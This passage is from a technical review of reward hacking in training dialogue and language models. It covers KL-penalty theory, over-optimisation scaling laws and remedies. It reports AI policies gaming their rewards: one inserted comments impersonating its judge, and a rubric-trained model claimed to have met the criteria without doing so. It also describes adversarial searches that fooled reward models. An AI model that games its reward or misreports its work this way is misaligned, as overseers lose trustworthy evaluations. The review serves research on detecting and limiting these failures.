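R = success + 0.1 · C

S is the average negative log-probability per token that a GPT-2 model assigns to the reply, so a lower value means more predictable text. C is a classifier's estimate of how well each turn follows from the one before.

The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds.

| Training | Success rate (percent) | Range over five runs | S (lower is better) | C (percent) |
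|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 91.0 | one model | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Success as reward | 97.1 | 95.7–98.5 | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Success and S | 90.8 | 79.6–96.9 | 0.83 | 93.9 |
| Success and C | 88.8 | 84.0–92.4 | 0.85 | 93.5 |

Adding either score eliminated the average gain in success and made results vary far more between runs. C did not rise even when it was rewarded. The results look better in the main text of the paper because its table shows only two of the five seeds for each mixed reward, and C improved in both. Cheng and colleagues do report all five seeds in the appendix and call the training unstable.

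S is also a doubtful measure of quality. Human replies in the test data average 1.44 on it, worse than any of the trained models. In the paper's examples, a stock reply with a phone number and postcode scores 0.34, a human reply telling the customer to look out for a blue Tesla scores 1.38, and the garbled "Cote is cb21uf", which combines a restaurant's name and postcode, scores 1.49. These replies would add 0.29, 0.07 and 0.07 to the reward, so the reward clearly favors stock phrases and barely distinguishes the lively human reply from the garbled one.

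### Current reward models and judges

Newer and larger scorers have similar faults, which are clearest in mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a run in which the reward from a language-model evaluator kept rising while the solutions' accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for as few as 1 percent of the problems prevented this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained against a judge learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge.

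Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. A reward model predicts how people would judge a reply. The attacking policy's reward was

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, T is the average score of ordinary replies to that prompt, and λ and C are constants. The policy had to find replies that the first model rated above average and the second rated as low as possible.

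Human judges confirmed that the attack worked in 100, 83 and 79 percent of the sampled cases. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the same weakness that Deriu and colleagues found in USR. The 70-billion-parameter model gave high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model could give high scores to text without punctuation.

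Training a policy on each reward model for three times the usual number of steps succeeded much less often, in 18 to 24 percent of cases. In a related test with simulated preferences, such policies often still wrote good replies with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A deliberate search can therefore make a score look much more dangerous than ordinary training would. Deriu and colleagues' results are harder to discount on these grounds, because their policies collapsed without a second model to guide them towards bad replies. But those policies also trained for thousands of updates, compared with 240 steps here.

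Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the replies they had found to the training data of a smaller reward model, as examples to reject. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and policies trained with the new model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. This worked better than Deriu and Cieliebak's attempt with AutoJudge, perhaps because the bad examples came from attacks on the model itself. The retrained model could still fail against a different attack, as ATT did after its own retraining.

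## Why a score that ranks well can train badly, and what limits the damage

AutoJudge matched human ratings more closely than individual raters matched each other, yet the policy trained on it learned to write empty replies. This can happen because the correlation is measured on test replies that people or existing systems wrote, and a kind of reply that is rare among them barely affects it. Training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including replies on which nobody has checked the score.

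### Where training with a KL penalty leads

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that training would reach if it fully maximised the score minus the KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

As before, ρ is the starting model, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the numerators over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to one. If one reply scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 1.2 when β is 0.5, and 7.4 when β is 0.05. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for rewards based on human preferences and for automatic checks of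 correctness. The formula doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so it also applies to BERTScore and DialogRPT.

Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the reply with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the score measured quality perfectly. The policy would always give the same excellent reply to a given conversation.

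To see what the formula does to a flawed score, suppose a conversation has only three possible replies. The good reply has a score of 0.60 and a true quality of 1, the bland one has a score of 0.50 and a true quality of 0.5, and the broken one has a score of 0.80 and a true quality of 0.

| Policy | Good | Bland | Broken | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.65 |
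| Trained, β = 0.5 | 34.1% | 64.2% | 1.7% | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Trained, β = 0.05 | 31.9% | 9.9% | 58.1% | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Best of four samples | 73.4% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 0.59 | 0.85 |

On the starting model's replies, the score correlates with quality at 0.69, higher than BERTScore or DialogRPT did in everyday conversation. A test on 50 of these replies would have a 60 percent chance of containing no broken replies. After training with β = 0.05, the correlation falls to −0.85 on the policy's replies.

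The last row shows why re-ranking can work where training fails. However large the broken reply's lead in score, a re-ranker chooses it only if it is among the four samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. In training, the size of the lead matters. With β at 0.05, the broken reply would end up with 3 percent of the probability if it scored 0.61, and with 98 percent if it scored 0.99. No value of β raises the average quality in this example above 0.69.

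Re-ranking gives no such protection against common faults. If the bland reply had the highest score, the top-ranked of four samples would be bland 99 percent of the time. NAISTeacher had this problem because its ranking favored replies that gave away the answer, and GPT-3.5 often wrote such replies.

The starting model also matters. If the broken reply began with a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, training with β at 0.05 would raise it to only about 0.014. This is a good reason to remove repetition, speaker labels and similar faults with supervised training before using a reward.

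The formula describes the end point of training, but a short run can stop far from it. In the Cornell run, the label "teacher:" could have added about 0.06 to the reward. With β at its initial value of 0.001, the odds of the labelled reply would be multiplied by e⁶⁰ at the end point, but about 200 small updates could not have brought the policy close to that.

### What theory can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* proves a lower limit on how much quality changes when a policy moves away from its starting point:

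ΔQ / σ_Q ≥ (1/c) · [ ΔS / σ_S − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ]

ΔQ and ΔS are the changes in average quality and average score. The standard deviations σ_Q and σ_S and the correlation c are computed over the starting policy's replies. The chi-squared divergence χ², which measures how far the policy has moved, is the average of π/ρ over the new policy's replies, minus 1. If the bracket is positive, quality has improved.

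This condition is hard for a weakly correlated score to meet. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ΔS/σ_S cannot exceed √χ², so the guarantee covers only policies that gain nearly as much score as their distance allows. A policy must achieve more than 80 percent of that maximum if the correlation is 0.6, and more than 95 percent if it is 0.3, which is towards the upper end for BERTScore in everyday conversation. Small steps come closest to the maximum. In the invented case, the policy with β at 0.5 achieves 99 percent of it, and the theorem guarantees an improvement. The policy with β at 0.05 achieves 57 percent, less than the 72 percent required.

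*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare. A policy can then make its average reward arbitrarily high by very occasionally writing a reply that the score greatly overrates. The quality of its replies doesn't improve, and the penalty doesn't prevent this because the policy's KL divergence from the original model can stay close to zero.

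BERTScore can't exceed 1, and DialogRPT's sigmoid scores lie between 0 and 1, so neither can fail in this way. Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a remedy. A developer who trains on DialogRPT's raw output h to avoid the sigmoid's compression loses this protection. The danger may be small in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found a roughly normal distribution, without heavy tails. A search for high-scoring strings found some, but they were so improbable that writing one in every hundred replies would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the reward by about 0.02.

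A bounded score can still rate a bad reply highly, as with the broken reply that scored 0.80. Kwa and colleagues also prove that quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, but the proof assumes that errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They acknowledge that real errors don't seem to be independent. A policy can learn to exploit errors tied to a particular kind of reply, such as DialogRPT's high scores for "Hello" and BERTScore's for short replies.

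### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. The gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

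They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one formula for re-ranking and another for reinforcement learning:

R = d (a − b d) for re-ranking

R = d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the gain in the gold score, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it returns at about 2.7 times the peak distance. For re-ranking, the KL divergence with n samples is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the re-ranking formula using at most 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the result of a test with 60,000.

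Random noise in the score can't account for the fall. If the score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gain in quality is

ΔQ = ΔS · Var(Q) / ( Var(Q) + Var(noise) )

The fraction of a gain in score that is real equals the squared correlation between score and quality, so with a correlation of 0.3 only 9 percent of the gain would be real. This effect alone would never lower quality, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in quality mainly to replies outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary replies that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

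Larger proxies and more training data improved the results, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak than re-ranking, so re-ranking's large advantage in the invented case isn't a general rule.

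*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits preference training methods such as DPO, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's reply. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, re-ranking has at least one threshold beyond which stronger selection lowers quality. The invented case has such a threshold at ten samples, where the share of good replies peaks at 88 percent. With a hundred samples, 63 percent of the chosen replies are broken.

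All these curves describe models of human preference, and most rely on another model as the judge. Their constants don't carry over to BERTScore or DialogRPT. To find the peak for either score, a developer would have to collect human ratings of the policy's replies at several points in training.

### Limits on distance and length

A stronger KL penalty is the most general remedy. *Correlated Proxies* measures how much it helps, using a smaller reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, which fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. With the best KL penalty it rose slightly, to 16.81, and with the best penalty on the chi-squared divergence it rose to 16.94. *Correlated Proxies* chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy can't do.

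The chi-squared penalty is larger for unusual replies. In the invented case, the broken reply's probability rises from 1 to 58 percent, a factor of 58. The KL penalty uses the logarithm of that factor, about 4, while the chi-squared penalty uses the factor itself.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from going too far, but at any given distance the quality was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Their finding is compatible with the figures above, because *Correlated Proxies* compared the penalty with a run that had continued well past its peak.

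Too strong a penalty can also make the model worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of training with automatically checked rewards, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mix of rewarded answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would otherwise produce. A dialogue model that starts out dull will therefore stay dull under a strong penalty. In the table above, a β of 0.5 keeps the broken reply rare but leaves 64 percent of replies bland.

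*GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, applies the penalty selectively and adjusts it during training. It reached about the same proxy reward as training without a penalty, and did much better on measures that weren't part of the reward. It is still an open question whether this would work for dialogue.

Limits on length are simpler and can be very effective against padding. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos. Their metric ignored synonyms, so the model learned to list many emotion words in the hope of hitting the right ones. The researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the answer had more words than the reference. They tried three versions, where m is the number of words in the answer and k the number in the reference:

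1 / (m − k + 1), k / m, and log k / log m

For an answer of six words and a reference of three, these are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.61. All three versions stopped the overlong answers, and the model's score fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The first version, which is the strictest, made the reward deteriorate during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two.

A penalty on long replies suits DialogRPT and BERTScore recall better than BERTScore F1, which can favour very short replies. F1 needs a minimum length, but that can encourage filler, such as the speaker labels that Huber and colleagues' GPT-2 repeated. Controlling length also does not remove other faults. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

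### Several rewards, and gates between them

Combining scores helps if a reply with an undeservedly high score on one does badly on another. In Yan and colleagues' translation models, adding BERTScore to BLEURT prevented the collapse. Adding BERTScore F1 to updown would not help against the "teacher:" label, which raised updown without lowering F1.

Adding more rewards can also make results worse. Lian and colleagues got their best results with two rewards, accuracy and correct format, and worse results with all five of their rewards combined, which they attribute to interference between the objectives.

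Developers of preference models often train several and combine their scores, for example by taking the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes this, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models trained on similar data are likely to share some errors. The faults of BERTScore and DialogRPT are more varied because BERTScore compares texts while DialogRPT predicts votes, but neither measures whether a reply teaches anything.

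Gating updown with a relevance score seems more promising than summing it with other scores, because updown barely measures relevance. Multiplying updown by human-vs-rand, as in DialogRPT's own ensemble, would reduce the reward for an irrelevant reply. A developer could also set the reward to zero whenever human-vs-rand falls below a threshold. The policy would then earn nothing for a popular reply below the threshold, but if all its replies fell below it, they would all score zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

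There is little evidence for either gate. DialogRPT's developers found that the product agreed better with human choices than the feedback scores alone, but they tested only fixed replies. For GPT-4's replies in the BEA task, multiplying average updown by average human-vs-rand gives 0.37 without the label "teacher:" and 0.45 with it, so the gate would still reward the label. The experiments with ATT are another reason for caution, because generators learned to fool a combination of human-vs-machine and human-vs-rand.

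*Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains the policy to match the scores of human replies rather than maximize the score. The teachers' replies in the BEA task averaged 0.37 on updown. With that as the target, there would be no reason to add a label that lifts the score to 0.52. The method requires human replies, so DialogRPT would lose the advantage of working without them. It adds little to BERTScore, because a reference compared with itself always scores 1, which is already the maximum. Matching teachers is also a doubtful aim where judges preferred the systems' replies, as they did in the BEA evaluation.

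### Re-ranking, early stopping and human checks

Re-ranking has the best practical record for DialogRPT, because NAISTeacher used it and won the human evaluation, though nobody isolated its contribution. It takes more computation, since the system must generate several replies for every one it sends. It also doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that always choosing the top-scoring reply can make hacking worse when the reward model is flawed. Generating a moderate number of candidates limits the risk. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also recommends choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen.

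Early stopping needs a second measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method called constrained PPO, which begins with trial runs that maximise the proxy without a KL penalty. The developer notes the proxy score at which a better judge's ratings begin to fall, then trains the real policy only up to that score. The trial runs take extra compute, but the models in the BEA experiments were small enough that such runs would have been practical.

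The second measure must be able to detect the fault. BLEU and METEOR are poor choices for a policy trained on BERTScore, because all three compare the reply with the same reference. A reference-free score can reveal more. Huber and colleagues' T5 kept the same BERTScore F1, but its human-vs-machine score fell, which could have served as a warning. In *GARDO*'s image experiments, training without a penalty also looked successful on the proxy, and only the measures outside the reward showed the loss of quality and variety.

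Human checks are the most reliable, and a few are enough to catch gross failures. If 58 percent of a policy's replies are broken, a person who reads ten will almost certainly see one. If 1.7 percent are broken, a sample of ten will contain none 84 percent of the time, but a sample of 200 will contain none only 3 percent of the time. Measuring quality takes more work, because even with 100 comparisons between two models, the preference rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A hundred comparisons are enough to notice a collapse like the one in Gandhi and colleagues' DailyDialog run, but too few to confirm a small improvement.

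### Preference models, model judges and rubrics

Developers now mostly train open-ended replies on other kinds of reward, such as preference models, which learn from pairs of replies that people have compared and use the same loss as DialogRPT. Updown is in effect a preference model too, trained on Reddit votes instead of deliberate comparisons. The newer models have better data for this purpose because their annotators judge how good a reply is for the person who asked. That data is still noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two prominent projects in which annotators agreed on 68 and 72 percent of comparisons.

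*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) says that preference models tend to overrate length, phrasing and style. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, says that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with performance in use. The failures can look like those of older scores. In an extreme example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), a model asked to name a company that gives back to its community wrote line after line about ensuring "compliance", "transparency" and "trust". The proxy reward model scored this response 7.1, and the gold reward model scored it −0.9.

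A model judge is a language model that grades a reply according to written instructions. It can consider the whole conversation, but Gandhi and colleagues' policy still learned to fool a small judge.

Rubrics are meant to make the judge's task more definite. A rubric lists separate criteria for each question, and the judge decides only whether the reply meets each one. The reward is

R = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ / Σ (positive wⱼ)

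where gⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j met and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is its weight, which is negative for mistakes. One rubric for a question about neck pain gives 9 points for advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, gives 6 for advice to text less, and takes away 5 for not saying when to see a doctor. If these were the only criteria, a reply that met the first and made the mistake would get (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27.

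Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, show how this can fail too. They first trained a model on answers to science questions from a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise the score. They then trained the smaller model with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as the judge, and it increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without doing so. When asked to derive a physical formula, it stated that the derivation was present, the answer was at least 7,000 words long and the rubric criteria were met. The judge gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to another model's answer, which did supply formulas.

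After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2 percent of the responses. The researchers told the same judge to regrade these, give no credit for bare claims, and quote the text that met each criterion. They also checked the quotations. The average score over all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404. For 41 percent of the questions, the judge had originally given full marks to all eight sampled responses, so the rubric score no longer separated better responses from worse ones for those questions.

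The problem occurred despite the usual safeguards in the default settings, which were a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) and a penalty for overlong responses. Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve it either. In a run without that instruction, the model learned to write outlines of what the reader should explain, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

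A different starting model did much better. The smaller model wrote its own responses and learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, which had access to the rubric, gave for each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged 1.7 percent of its responses, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The small change in score is weaker evidence than the low flag rate, because the judge regraded only flagged responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first model had picked up claims of compliance from the larger model's complete answers, and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. This fits the formula for the optimum, in which a fault that is common at the start needs only a small advantage in score to become dominant.

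Such a fault is easier to fix in a rubric than in BERTScore or DialogRPT. The researchers could correct the judge by rewriting its instructions. DialogRPT would need new training data to stop rewarding "teacher:", and BERTScore has no instructions to change.
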